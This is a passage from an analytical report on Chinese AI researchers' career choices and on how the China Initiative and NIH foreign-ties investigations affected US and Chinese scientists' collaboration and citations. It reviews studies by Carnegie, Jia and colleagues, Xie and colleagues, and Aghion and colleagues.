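The change seems to have happened in decisions about graduate school. In MacroPolo's study of the 2018 conference, 35% of the Chinese-born authors had gone to graduate school in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports figures from The Economist showing that by 2025 about three-fifths had continued their studies there. The two samples differ in method and the older one is small, but a gap of 25 points is too large to be chance. Doctoral students also make up much of the conference, since nearly half of China's researchers at this level are still in education, compared with around 30%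 in the West. A shift in where young people study therefore shows up quickly in the tracker but hardly at all in a follow-up of people who had already settled. Studies of doctoral enrolment across all sciences can examine that choice more directly.

Carnegie attributes the rise in retention to China's growing AI industry and to tighter American visa rules, particularly for graduate students in science and engineering. Damien Ma, who led the study with Binyi Yang, told The News International that pay at Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot is now "pretty comparable" to pay in Silicon Valley. The tracker can't separate the two causes, because they strengthened over the same years and affected the same graduates. A better test would compare Chinese universities whose students face the strictest visa checks with similar universities whose students don't.

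Measures to stop researchers from leaving the United States would have addressed the roughly one-tenth of the 2019 group who left over six years. Most of the change came from researchers who never moved there. If arrivals stay low, the high stay rate will apply to fewer and fewer people as the existing group eventually retires.

### The Economist's lower estimate

The Economist estimated that 51% of authors at the 2025 conference had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The 2019 figure is identical to MacroPolo's and may come from it. Carnegie's figure for the 2025 conference is 57%.

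Whether chance could explain the 6-point gap depends on the size of The Economist's sample. Suppose it took 600 papers, about a tenth of the conference. At the average of 4.4 authors per paper, that gives about 2,600 people. If their origins were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 points either way, but people tend to write with others from the same university or country. In the worst case, everyone on a paper shares an origin, so the sample effectively contains 600 observations and the margin grows to about 4 points. Carnegie's margin is only about 1 point, so even in the worst case a 6-point gap would rarely occur by chance.

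The methods must therefore differ. Carnegie traced only the authors whose full careers it could reconstruct, from first degree to current employer. If authors of Chinese origin were more likely to list their first degree on OpenReview, they would be overrepresented, and a larger sample would not correct this. The two estimates would agree exactly if 47% of the 15,400 authors whom Carnegie left out were of Chinese origin. Sampling papers instead of people could also matter, since an author with five accepted papers has five chances to appear.

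The two sources disagree on how many authors come from China but largely agree on what those authors do afterwards. City AM reports that almost 70% of the researchers with Chinese first degrees in The Economist's data had stayed in China, compared with 69% in Carnegie's. It also reports that 37% of top researchers work in China, compared with Carnegie's 41%. In both datasets, the share working in China is about 72% of the share who started there.

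Reweighting Carnegie's sample so that 51% of the researchers are of Chinese origin weakens the headline that China has overtaken the United States. China's share of the workforce falls to about 37%, which matches The Economist's figure, and the American share rises to about 35% or 36%. China's lead shrinks from 6 points to about 1, so on that evidence the two countries are roughly level. Both estimates still show a very large change since 2019, when American institutions employed more than five times as many of these researchers as Chinese ones did.

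### What a single conference leaves out

NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the group that MacroPolo's tracker first described as the top fifth of the field is now much larger. If the additional places went mostly to fast-growing Chinese universities, the Chinese share would rise even if the very best researchers were distributed as before. MacroPolo's 2022 edition found the United States still well ahead as a workplace for the top 2%. A tracker that followed a fixed number of researchers, such as those who wrote the 200 highest-rated papers, would avoid the problem caused by the conference's growth.

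For the wider field, Phoenix cites Digital Science figures of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. That is a ratio of more than three to one, compared with about 1.2 to 1 in Carnegie's count. Similarly, China dominates the broad AI literature but has a weaker position at the top conferences.

The tracker's most serious omission is companies that publish little. Google ranked first among institutions in the 2022 tracker, and Peking University ranks first in 2025. Google may employ relatively fewer top researchers than before, or it may publish less of their work, which would make the American share look smaller than it is. Readers can't determine from the tracker which explanation is right.

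Lists of contributors and staff give some idea of who works at AI companies, but the results vary widely. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, Phoenix reports, far below the roughly 42% among American-based NeurIPS authors. OpenAI's list may include engineers and other staff who would never appear at an academic conference. A leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory suggested that half came from China.

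Chinese companies are easier to study when they name all their authors. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 people credited on seven main papers from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, and found that over half had never held an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China, and the length of their stay did not predict whether they returned. But DeepSeek's author lists are a poor basis for measuring return rates, because they leave out almost everyone who trained in the United States and stayed there. The finding that over half had no affiliation outside China is sounder, and it fits the tracker.

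## The China Initiative and scientists in the United States

Around the time joint research began to decline in many fields, American officials were running two campaigns against undisclosed ties to China. The Justice Department brought criminal cases under the China Initiative. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, separately asked universities to investigate scientists who held its grants. Several researchers have looked for effects on the scientists exposed to these campaigns.

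### The prosecutions

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, saying that Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Session’s China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) lists several goals that concern business, such as those on trade secret theft, foreign investment and threats to supply chains. Another goal is to deal with "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for researchers in universities, laboratories and the defence industry who are drawn into transferring technology against American interests.

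That goal brought professors into the programme. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2023, reports that the government publicly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen of them. The most prominent accusation was that scientists had hidden ties to Chinese institutions when applying for federal grants, which is much less serious than passing secrets to China.

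In *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement*, a law firm's note to clients, Kwok (2022) calls the programme's record mixed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. They admitted they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. By then Chen's laboratory had closed and the research group had scattered. The trial of Anming Hu, formerly of the University of Tennessee, ended without a verdict. One juror told The Intercept (2021) that "it was the most ridiculous case." A judge acquitted Hu in September 2021.

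In December 2021, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a former head of Harvard's chemistry department, of lying to federal authorities about ties to China and of tax offences. His case grew out of the NIH's inquiries, according to Inside Higher Ed.

The programme ended on 23 February 2022, when Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, announced the results of a review. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that genuine security concerns had driven the department, but that grouping cases under a China label had created a harmful perception that it applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. From then on, the division would supervise academic cases itself and consider the evidence of intent, the link to national or economic security, and whether a civil or administrative penalty would be enough. Scientists who voluntarily corrected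 their disclosures would be less likely to face prosecution. Tong (2025) reported in *‘It Won’t Take Long Until It’s My Turn’* that by August 2025 officials were considering reviving the programme.

### The NIH letters

The NIH campaign began slightly earlier, on 20 August 2018, when the agency's director, Francis Collins, wrote to American universities about foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. Later that year the agency began emailing universities about particular staff members. *Pall of Suspicion* (Mervis, 2023), an investigation for the journal Science, found that the most common accusation was that a researcher held an undisclosed post in China and was spending some of the agency's money on work there. The universities then investigated their own employees and treated the results as confidential personnel matters. The NIH defended the secrecy as a way to protect the scientists'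 privacy.

Published counts vary because they cover different dates and different stages of the process. In June 2020 the NIH had a list of 399 scientists "of possible concern", according to *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe*, a report in Science. The FBI had flagged 121 of them, and their own institutions had flagged another 44. By July 2021 the NIH's disclosed cases involved 93 institutions and 214 scientists, and 90% of these cases concerned money or activities in China. By March 2023 Mervis counted 246 scientists at about 100 institutions, 103 of whom had lost their jobs.

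The number of scientists who lost their jobs because of the letters was therefore about four times the number of academics the Justice Department charged. The letters also attracted much less attention than the prosecutions, since a dismissal leaves no public court record. Of the five scientists Mervis profiled, only one had spoken publicly before, and only one had fought back successfully, winning a large settlement from the university that dismissed her.

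### Reasons and objections

The NIH's best evidence for its investigations is that they often confirmed its suspicions. Of the 399 scientists on its 2020 list, 256 had positive findings and about 76 had negative ones, with the rest pending, so roughly three in four of the settled cases confirmed a problem. The NIH made these judgements itself, but ProPublica also found apparent cases of nondisclosure. Its article *The Trump Administration Drove Him Back to China* blames the crackdown for the loss of a talented scientist, but also reports that more than 20 other professors in Thousand Talents, a Chinese state recruitment programme, seemed not to have fully disclosed their work in China to their universities or the NIH. Michael Lauer, who ran the agency's grants to outside researchers, argued that scientists who hide such things can't be trusted about their data either.

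Broader evidence of Chinese espionage supports the Justice Department's case. *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 152 incidents, about 4 a year from 2000 to 2009 and 10 a year from 2010 to 2020. CSIS cautions that the press and the government also became more willing to report such cases and blame China for them. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes an organised system that includes hacking, theft by employees and technology transfer disguised as collaboration.

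But most of this evidence concerns companies and government secrets. *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (Lee and Li, 2021) cites a study by the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, which found that only 3% of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act involved possible theft from academic research institutions. Academic scientists publish most of what they discover, so they have fewer secrets to steal. The stronger argument for investigating them is that when a grant applicant leaves out a Chinese post, the funding agency can't judge a conflict of interest or notice that two governments are paying for the same working hours. That argument justifies enforcing disclosure, but it doesn't explain why prosecutors handled so many of these cases as crimes within a programme against espionage.

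Critics also accuse the government of ethnic profiling. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a law-review analysis of cases under the same act, found that Asian defendants were significantly more likely than others to be charged with espionage but not convicted of it. This may mean that prosecutors charged innocent Asian people more often. The article notes that differences in who commits espionage might explain part of the pattern in charges, and that defendants who are not convicted may still be guilty.

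Another objection is that universities had encouraged the ties that later got people into trouble. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 80% of those who answered the question said their university had encouraged collaboration with China before 2018, and 3% said it still did. About a fifth to a quarter of the scientists Lee and Li surveyed said their institution had given no clear guidance on reporting conflicts of interest. Undisclosed posts seem to have been common, but so were unclear rules, and there is little public evidence that these scientists passed secrets to China.

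Critics give most weight to the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear an investigation. It can do more harm than the investigations because it reaches people nobody has accused. In 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American, Asian immigrant and Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a medical journal column. The effect is hard to measure because much of it consists of projects that never start.

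### Citations to life scientists with Chinese coauthors

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, estimated the damage among life scientists, the main recipients of NIH funding. They used Dimensions and PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, to find scientists based in the United States who had led at least two papers between 2010 and 2014, counting a paper's last author and any corresponding author as its leaders.

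The treated group is 35,140 scientists who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution in those years. The comparison group is 78,086 scientists who had written with colleagues in other foreign countries but had no Chinese coauthor from 2010 to 2018. The researchers followed both groups' papers from 2015 to 2021. They took 2019 as the first year in which the investigations could affect publications, because papers take time to appear.

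This is a difference-in-differences design, and the group averages show the basic comparison. Each figure is the average number of citations to all the papers a scientist published in one year.

| Scientists with | 2015–2018 | 2019–2021 | Change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese coauthors | 383.8 | 147.4 | −0.96 |
| Other foreign coauthors | 114.0 | 47.9 | −0.87 |

Citations fell in both groups because newer papers had had less time to collect them. Logarithms turn proportional changes into differences, so the additional fall of 0.09 among scientists with Chinese coauthors is about 9%. The full model adjusts for other differences between the groups:

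log(1 + citations) = β × ties × post + scientist effect + year effect + + error

Here β is the estimated effect, "ties" is 1 for the treated group and 0 for the comparison group, and "post" is 1 from 2019 and 0 before. The scientist effect removes everything about a person that stays the same, and the year effect removes whatever affects everyone in a given year. The background term lets scientists with different early records, or with Asian surnames, follow different paths over time.

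| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| PubMed papers | −2.1% |
| Citations to PubMed papers | −10.1% |
| Papers outside PubMed | about +1% |
| Citations to papers outside PubMed | −5.7% |
| All papers | about −1% |
| Citations to all papers | −10.5% |

Scientists with Chinese ties published nearly as much as before, but their papers received fewer citations. In a version of the model that uses counts instead of logarithms, citations fell by about 8%, or roughly 13 per scientist for each year's papers.

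Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the papers got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite them. A third possibility is that a paper without a Chinese coauthor reaches fewer readers in China. The decline was similar in the 100 top-ranked journals and in other journals.

The accused scientists alone can't account for the estimated fall in citations. Even if all 214 in the 2021 count had belonged to the treated group, been cited as much as its average member and then lost every citation, the group's average would have fallen by only about 0.03 on the logarithmic scale, compared with the estimated 0.105. Most of the decline must therefore come from scientists who weren't accused, as it would under a chilling effect, or from something unrelated to the investigations.

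### Who lost most

The decline appeared at most universities and was no larger at those with publicly reported investigations. It was about the same for scientists at different career stages. Scientists with below-average output lost fewer citations, but a larger share of their earlier total.

The decline varied more by field. It was 2.7 points larger in fields where the share of papers with NIH funding was 14 percentage points higher, and 6 points larger in fields where the share of papers written jointly by American and Chinese institutions was 4 percentage points higher. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that scientists in public health and clinical research described much less pressure to cut ties than scientists in chemistry and biology did.

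Scientists with Asian surnames lost about as many citations overall as the others, but on different papers. Citations to their NIH-funded papers dropped by about 7 percentage points more than those of other treated scientists, while citations to their papers without NIH funding held up slightly better. They also lost far more citations to papers with Chinese funding. This suggests that they avoided the funding most likely to draw an investigation, though some may have kept Chinese grants and stopped acknowledging them.

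The researchers interviewed 12 scientists, about half of Chinese heritage, to help explain the quantitative results. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed the laboratory. Others had avoided new projects in China, or had lost access to Chinese equipment and a source of good students and postdocs. The few who felt largely unaffected were not of Chinese heritage.

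### Whether the pandemic explains the decline

Jia and colleagues found that the two groups followed similar trends before 2019. The decline remained when they matched scientists with similar records, counted highly cited papers instead of all citations, or left out papers about COVID. Few scientists in the sample moved abroad, so emigration made little difference to the result.

They also point out that the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. This is good evidence that the pandemic did not cause the gap in the number of papers, but it is weaker evidence for citations, because a 2019 paper collects most of its citations in 2020 and later. If the pandemic cut Chinese and American scientists off from each other's work, it could have reduced citations to papers already published.

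The differences between fields only partly separate the effect of the investigations from that of the pandemic. Jia and colleagues argue that the pandemic wouldn't have especially affected fields with more NIH money or more work with China. But China's long border closure would have hurt the fields that relied most on Chinese partners, so the 6-point gradient fits the pandemic as well as fear of investigators. The smaller gradient for NIH funding, and the losses of scientists with Asian surnames on NIH-funded papers, are better evidence that the investigations had an effect, because the effect of a border closure doesn't depend on who paid for the research.

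The estimated fall in all citations was 7.2% in the earlier version, which had data only to 2020, and 10.5% after the researchers added 2021 and enlarged the sample. A chilling effect would grow over time as abandoned projects failed to produce papers, but the effect of closed borders would also grow. Among all NIH-funded papers, the share with a foreign coauthor from any country fell modestly, from a peak of 34.1% in 2018 to 31.9% in 2023, according to *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health*.

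### What scientists said

Surveys can reveal fear that has not yet affected publications. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent employed at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, distributed the questionnaire through its members and 11 professional associations. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people received it.

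Of those who replied, 42% were afraid to conduct research, 65% were worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% had considered avoiding them in future. Of all respondents, 51% felt unsafe as academic researchers and 21% were unsure, which the paper reports together as 72% who did not feel safe. Even so, 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

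Respondents cited fear of government investigations (67%) and anti-Asian hate and violence (65%) about equally often as reasons for feeling unsafe. After adjusting for other answers, those who had often faced insults outside work had about three times the odds of considering a move abroad, compared with those who had faced none. Those who were afraid to conduct research had about 1.7 times the odds of those who were not. The China Initiative probably contributed to the general hostility but did not cause all of it.

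Lee and Li surveyed scientists at 83 leading American universities between May and July 2021. They wrote to everyone with a Chinese surname on their list of staff and graduate students, and to an equal number of others chosen at random. They received 1,949 replies, a response rate of 6.8%.

Lee and Li found that 98 of the 611 respondents who had recently done research involving China (16%) had ended or suspended a collaboration earlier than planned in the previous three years. The proportion was 19.5% among Chinese scientists and 11.9% among the others. When asked why, 60 of the 98, or about one in ten of the 611, said they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative. Of the 98, 38.8% mentioned travel bans or visa problems.

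Chinese scientists were much more likely than non-Chinese scientists to have limited their communication with partners in China (41% against 13%). Three-quarters of the non-Chinese scientists wanted the United States to be tougher on Chinese theft of intellectual property, compared with 40% of the Chinese scientists.

Self-selection is a serious problem for both surveys. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people who felt harmed by the China Initiative were more likely to reply, and that respondents knew the survey's purpose, so the results may exaggerate the harm. Fear could also bias the results in the opposite direction, since some of the scientists Lee and Li contacted suspected that the questionnaire was an FBI trap, and one admitted changing answers about work with China.

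Xie and colleagues compare their results with those of a smaller survey at the University of Michigan and four other universities, which had a much higher response rate (32%). A slightly larger share of people in the smaller survey felt unsafe (59%), but a smaller share had considered avoiding federal grants (28%, against 34% of the whole sample in Xie's survey) or moving to Asia (32%, against about 46%). The fear seems to have been widespread, but the larger surveys probably overstate how many people planned to act on it.

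### Departures for China

Because scientists who think about leaving may stay, Xie and colleagues also looked for actual moves. They searched Microsoft Academic Graph for authors with common Chinese surnames whose first paper had an American address, and counted them as leaving once they published from China and stopped listing an American institution.

SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain*, a Stanford summary of the published paper, reports that departures to all countries rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and that they increased by 75% after the China Initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China. The 75% increase is hard to interpret without the earlier trend, which the preprint's yearly counts of moves to China provide.

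| Year | All fields | Engineering and computer science |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 490 | 85 |
| 2015 | 715 | 110 |
| 2018 | 1,062 | 196 |
| 2021 | 1,490 | 298 |

Moves in all fields grew by 46% in the first three years, 49% in the next three and 40% in the three years after 2018. Xie and colleagues emphasise that the number leaving each year rose faster than before in absolute terms, but the growth rate did not increase. Most of the rise after 2018 could therefore have continued a trend that Chinese salaries and research money had already started. The trend might have slowed without the China Initiative, particularly during the pandemic, but the data can't show whether it would have.

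The latest counts may also be too high. Because the data stop in 2021, a scientist who published one paper from China that year and listed an American university again in 2022 would appear to have left for good. Professors who already lived in China and dropped an American title would count as departures too. Xie and colleagues note that far fewer scientists returned than stayed.

### Whether the findings apply to AI

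None of these three studies looks at AI researchers separately. Jia and colleagues studied life scientists, Lee and Li studied scientists and engineers generally, and Xie and colleagues combined computer science with engineering.

In the survey by Xie and colleagues, engineers and computer scientists had about twice the odds of being afraid to conduct research as mathematicians and physical scientists in similar posts, and about 1.6 times the odds of thinking about avoiding federal grants. They were no more likely to consider moving abroad. But engineers and computer scientists made up 35% of respondents and 18% of a roughly comparable census sample, and Xie and colleagues suspect that many replied because the China Initiative had affected them. The difference between fields may therefore partly reflect who chose to answer.

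Individual cases show that AI researchers were affected too. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer-vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and now heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A widely shared Chinese article sarcastically thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending back scientists like Zhu. The article is weak evidence of why he left, since Chinese universities were also making generous offers.

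The results for life scientists can't easily be applied to AI researchers. The effect on AI researchers may be smaller because they get little money from the NIH, but it could also be larger because China is their most important foreign partner. They can also take a job at a company and stop applying for federal grants, which would preserve their careers but might end their joint papers. Joint AI papers still grew slightly in 2021, even as the total across all fields fell, so any chilling effect in AI was probably too weak at that stage to outweigh the field's growth.

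A researcher could test this by repeating Jia and colleagues' comparison with AI scientists who had Chinese or European coauthors before 2018. Comparing those on federal grants with those at companies would help to distinguish the effect of fear of investigators from that of the pandemic. Closed borders would have disrupted both groups' work with China, but the rules on disclosing foreign ties in grant applications would have worried mainly scientists who depended on federal money.

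## Chinese researchers who had American coauthors

The American restrictions of 2018 also made it harder for researchers in China to find American partners. If Chinese research depended on those partners, it should have suffered when they withdrew. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, tested whether it did, using Scopus records of papers from across the natural sciences, medicine and engineering. They treated the China Initiative and the NIH's letters as a single shock because the two campaigns began within three months of each other.

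### Two groups of researchers in China

Aghion and colleagues started with 333,173 people who had Chinese names and worked at Chinese institutions until at least 2014. They then measured how much each person had relied on American coauthors from 2008 to 2012:

reliance = sum over all papers of (paper's share of the person's citations × American share of its authors)

Suppose a researcher wrote two papers. One has 30 citations and three authors, one of whom is American. The other has 10 citations and no American author. The first paper has three-quarters of the citations, so the researcher's reliance is 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25.

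The treated group is the 23,662 researchers who were in the top tenth on this measure and had no European coauthors. The comparison group is the 17,858 researchers who were in the top tenth for reliance on Europeans and had no American coauthors. Both groups worked from inside China with researchers in wealthy Western countries, so the pandemic border closure affected both. But the design leaves out everyone who worked with both Americans and Europeans, and those researchers published more on average than either group.

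The two groups also differed by field. A quarter of the treated researchers worked in the health sciences, compared with 14% of the comparison group. To correct for such differences, the team predicted how each person's output would have changed given field, career length and early record, and gave more weight to comparison researchers who resembled the treated ones. The estimate is sound if either correction is right. For each year from 2018 to 2021, the team then compared the two groups' changes in output since 2015. They skipped 2016 and 2017 because Donald Trump's election may have led researchers to expect restrictions.

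### Fewer citations and less-cited coauthors

| Yearly outcome per researcher | Average before | Estimated effect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 3.06 | −0.074 | −2% |
| Papers in the top 5% of journals | 0.179 | −0.016 | −9% |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 0.043 | −0.006 | −14% |
| Citations to the year's papers | 63.6 | −3.9 | −6% |
| Average H-index of coauthors | 14.9 | −0.4 | −3% |

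The treated researchers wrote almost as many papers as before, but fewer of those papers were prominent. They published about one fewer paper a year in top journals for every 60 researchers. The citation gap was, if anything, still widening in 2021, when the data end.

Citations from the United States fell by about 12%, but those from China and from countries outside the United States and Europe also fell by 4 or 5%, so the whole decline can't be explained by Americans citing their former partners less often. European citations held steady.

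The treated researchers' chance of publishing with a new American coauthor in a given year fell by 2 percentage points, from about 24%. Their chance of publishing with an American partner of more than five years rose by 1.5 points, from 10%. They still found new coauthors as often as before, but the new ones had weaker records, as measured by the H-index in the table. A scientist with an H-index of 15 has written 15 papers with at least 15 citations each.

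### Who lost most

Aghion and colleagues divided the researchers into thirds by their citations up to 2012.

| Researchers | Loss of citations | Loss of top-journal papers |
|---|---|---|
| Least cited third | 2.0 (6%) | 0.017 (22%) |
| Middle third | 3.3 (6%) | 0.041 (30%) |
| Most cited third | 15.9 (13%) | 0.053 (15%) |

The most cited third of researchers lost the most citations and the most top-journal papers in absolute terms. In percentage terms, they also lost the most citations but the fewest top-journal papers. The less cited researchers had published so rarely in top journals that losing very few papers was a large percentage drop.

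Losses were also larger in fields where Americans received a larger share of the citations to top-journal papers, which supports the idea that good substitutes for American coauthors were scarce there. Researchers in physics, materials science, chemistry and pharmacology lost the most, and those in medicine lost little. The team suggests that the pandemic may have encouraged American and Chinese scientists to work together in the life sciences, which would have hidden some of the losses.

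The American partner's role seems to have mattered too. Researchers who had relied mainly on American last authors, usually the heads of laboratories, had a 23% decline in top-journal papers, while those whose American partners were usually in the middle of the author list had no measurable decline. But the researchers who relied on American last authors were already diverging from their comparison group before 2018, so the 23% figure is doubtful. The analysis also omits computer science, where the team considers author order a poor guide to who did what.

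The top-journal results are also a poor guide to AI because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

### Four times the American share

If an American withdraws from a paper with three Chinese coauthors and the others find an equally good replacement, they lose nothing. If they lose only the American's contribution, and all four authors contributed equally, they lose a quarter of a paper. If the project collapses, they lose the whole paper, which is four times the American's share.

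Aghion and colleagues found that the treated researchers lost 0.004 top-journal papers a year when each paper was counted only by the American share of its authors, and 0.016, four times as many, when whole papers were counted. The whole-paper loss was 3.7 times as large for all papers and 3.4 times as large for citations. One would expect roughly these ratios if every lost American coauthor had been essential to the paper.

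The ratio for top journals is imprecise, because the 95% interval for the loss of 0.016 runs from about 0.004 to 0.028. Even if the other figure were exact, the ratio could be from 1 to 7. The citation ratio is more precise, with a range of roughly 2 to 5.

The ratio also doesn't show that Americans would have coauthored the missing papers. The treated researchers wrote slightly fewer papers with people from third countries as well, and the team suggests that some Americans had brought those partners in. Losing an American colleague could also mean losing equipment or advice used for other papers. But the calculation attributes the whole gap between the two groups to lost American coauthors, so anything else that held back the treated researchers after 2018 would also raise the ratio.

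### How firm the estimates are

*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024) reports a 13% loss of citations for the whole treated group in its abstract, but about 6% in its results section. The 6% is a loss of 3.862 citations on an average of 63.6, the same estimate as in the 2025 version. The 13% matches the loss for the most cited third. The 2025 revision therefore corrected the summary, and the measured effect did not change.

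A more serious problem with the 6% estimate is that the two groups' citations were already moving apart before 2018, by more than chance would explain (p = 0.006), which puts the parallel-trends assumption in doubt. The team's best answer is to divide each paper's citations by the average for its year. With this adjustment, the groups followed similar trends before 2018, and the loss is still about 5%.

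The top-journal result passes the test of earlier trends but depends on how the team ranked journals. When they used Scopus's ranking instead of their own, the loss was only 2% and could easily be zero. When they extended their own ranking to the top 10% of journals, the loss was about 5%.

The estimates for the three citation groups raise another doubt. Weighted by group size, the three citation losses average about 6.4, well above the estimate of 3.9 for the whole sample. The team estimated the groups separately, with separate corrections for each, so the size of the loss seems to depend a good deal on those corrections.

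They also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis on an earlier sample as if the shock had come in 2010. They found no significant loss, but this sample had only about 8,600 researchers, too few to detect a 6% fall reliably.

*Influence of political tensions on scientific productivity, citation impact, and knowledge combinations* (Li and Wang, 2024) also found that Chinese scientists with American collaborators lost output and citations. The losses were larger at prestigious institutions and among people with posts in both countries. Aghion and colleagues describe this effect as considerably smaller than the one they found, although their 2024 draft had said that Li and Wang replicated their results.

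They attribute the difference partly to the way Li and Wang matched researchers by their output just before the shock. If the treated researchers publish one paper every year and the comparison researchers publish one in about half of all years, matching selects the comparison researchers who happened to publish every year before 2018. Afterwards, the comparison researchers' output falls back to about half a paper a year. The treated researchers then appear to have gained half a paper a year relative to them, which would hide a real loss.

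This objection is sound, and the flaw would make Li and Wang's estimate too small. Li and Wang also counted anyone with even one American coauthor as treated, so their group probably relied less on Americans. That alone is unlikely to explain a much smaller effect, because citations still fell by 4% when Aghion and colleagues included everyone with at least one American coauthor.

The two teams also disagree about what the researchers did next. Li and Wang found that the researchers published more domestic papers and more papers with coauthors in countries other than the United States, while Aghion's team found no shift towards Chinese coauthors.

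It is hardest to tell whether researchers in China turned to Europe. If they did, those who already had European partners may have gained contacts and projects, and the 6% would combine one group's loss with the other's gain. The design can't test for this because the restrictions also affected the natural benchmark, which is how often the comparison researchers began working with Americans.

Two findings are evidence against a large European gain. The European share of authorship on Chinese papers was 2.4% in both 2017 and 2021. *The Displacement Effects of US-China Political Tensions* (Geng, Wu and Chen, 2025), a study of 29 countries, found that China's ties with some other advanced economies also weakened. If European ties were among them, the comparison group declined too, and the true loss is larger than 6%.

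Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found no similar fall in productivity among researchers in China, but they compared people who cited American work with people who cited British work. Researchers can cite American papers without having an American coauthor, so this result doesn't contradict a fall among those who had one.

### From individual losses to a national total

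Aghion and colleagues estimate that China would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021 without the shock, instead of 60,000. They began with the American share of authorship on China's top-journal papers, which fell from 12% in 2017 to 7% in 2021, while the European share stayed at 6%. They applied that five-point fall to the 60,000 papers, which gives 3,000, and multiplied by the ratio of four to get the difference of 12,000.

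They call this a loss of about 20%, but 12,000 is 20% of the 60,000 papers that China did publish. It is only 17% of the 72,000 that China would have published without the shock. If the shock had removed 20% of that total, China would have lost 15,000 papers out of 75,000.

The same method gives a much smaller loss, about 4%, for Chinese papers of all kinds. The American share of their authorship fell 1.1 points, from 3.5% to 2.4%, and multiplying that drop by 3.7 gives the estimate. Americans had contributed to many of the best Chinese papers but to few ordinary ones.

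Most of the estimated loss of top-journal papers is extrapolated. The treated researchers lost about 355 such papers a year, or around 1% of China's 2017 total. The rest of the estimate comes from applying their ratio to everyone else, and that ratio depends on how journals are ranked.

| Journals counted | Loss of whole papers | Loss by American share | Ratio | National loss if the share fell 5 points |
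|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5%, team's ranking | 0.016 | 0.004 | 4.0 | 20% |
| Top 10%, team's ranking | 0.045 | 0.016 | 2.8 | 14% |
| Top 5%, Scopus's ranking | 0.010 | 0.006 | 1.7 | 8% |

The 5-point fall is uncertain too. In the 2024 draft, the team estimated the aggregate fall at 1.5% of China's top-journal output and the national loss at about 6%. The estimates for individual researchers did not change between drafts, so the national loss more than tripled only because the team measured the fall in American collaboration differently.

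Some of the 5-point fall would probably have happened without the shock. An earlier draft, *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023), describes the American share of top-journal papers as already declining before 2018 and falling faster afterwards.

China's growth complicates the estimate further. If 355 papers were about 1% of the 2017 total, that total was roughly 35,000. Twelve per cent of 35,000 and 7% of 60,000 both equal 4,200 papers, so the American contribution may hardly have changed in absolute terms. In that case, the 12,000 missing papers are growth that didn't happen, and the estimate assumes that work with Americans would otherwise have grown as fast as Chinese science as a whole. The main evidence for that assumption is the steady European share.

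### Dependence of a person and of a country

The treated researchers lost a noticeable part of their impact, but China's overall loss was proportionally smaller because they were only about 7% of the researchers the team started with. Their combined loss of about 92,000 citations a year was 1.4% of all citations to Chinese papers in 2017, or about a third of one year's growth. Even a 20% loss of top-journal papers would equal only one or two years' growth at the pace of 2017 to 2021, and the total would keep rising from that lower level.

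The team also estimated that if all remaining joint work with Americans ended, China would lose a further 9% of its papers and 14% of its citations. For top journals, the same calculation gives a loss of 28% (7% times four). On these figures, China could do most of its ordinary research without American partners, but its best research would suffer considerably, at least for a few years. The share of its research at risk is also shrinking, so the same break would do less damage later.

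These estimates cover only partnerships that a government can interrupt. About half of China's top-journal papers have at least one author who works or has worked at an American institution, according to Aghion and colleagues. Many of those authors probably trained in the United States and went home, and they kept their skills when joint projects ended. If fewer Chinese students trained in America, this tie would weaken, but the effect on Chinese papers would take years to appear.

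## Citations and doctoral choices after 2016

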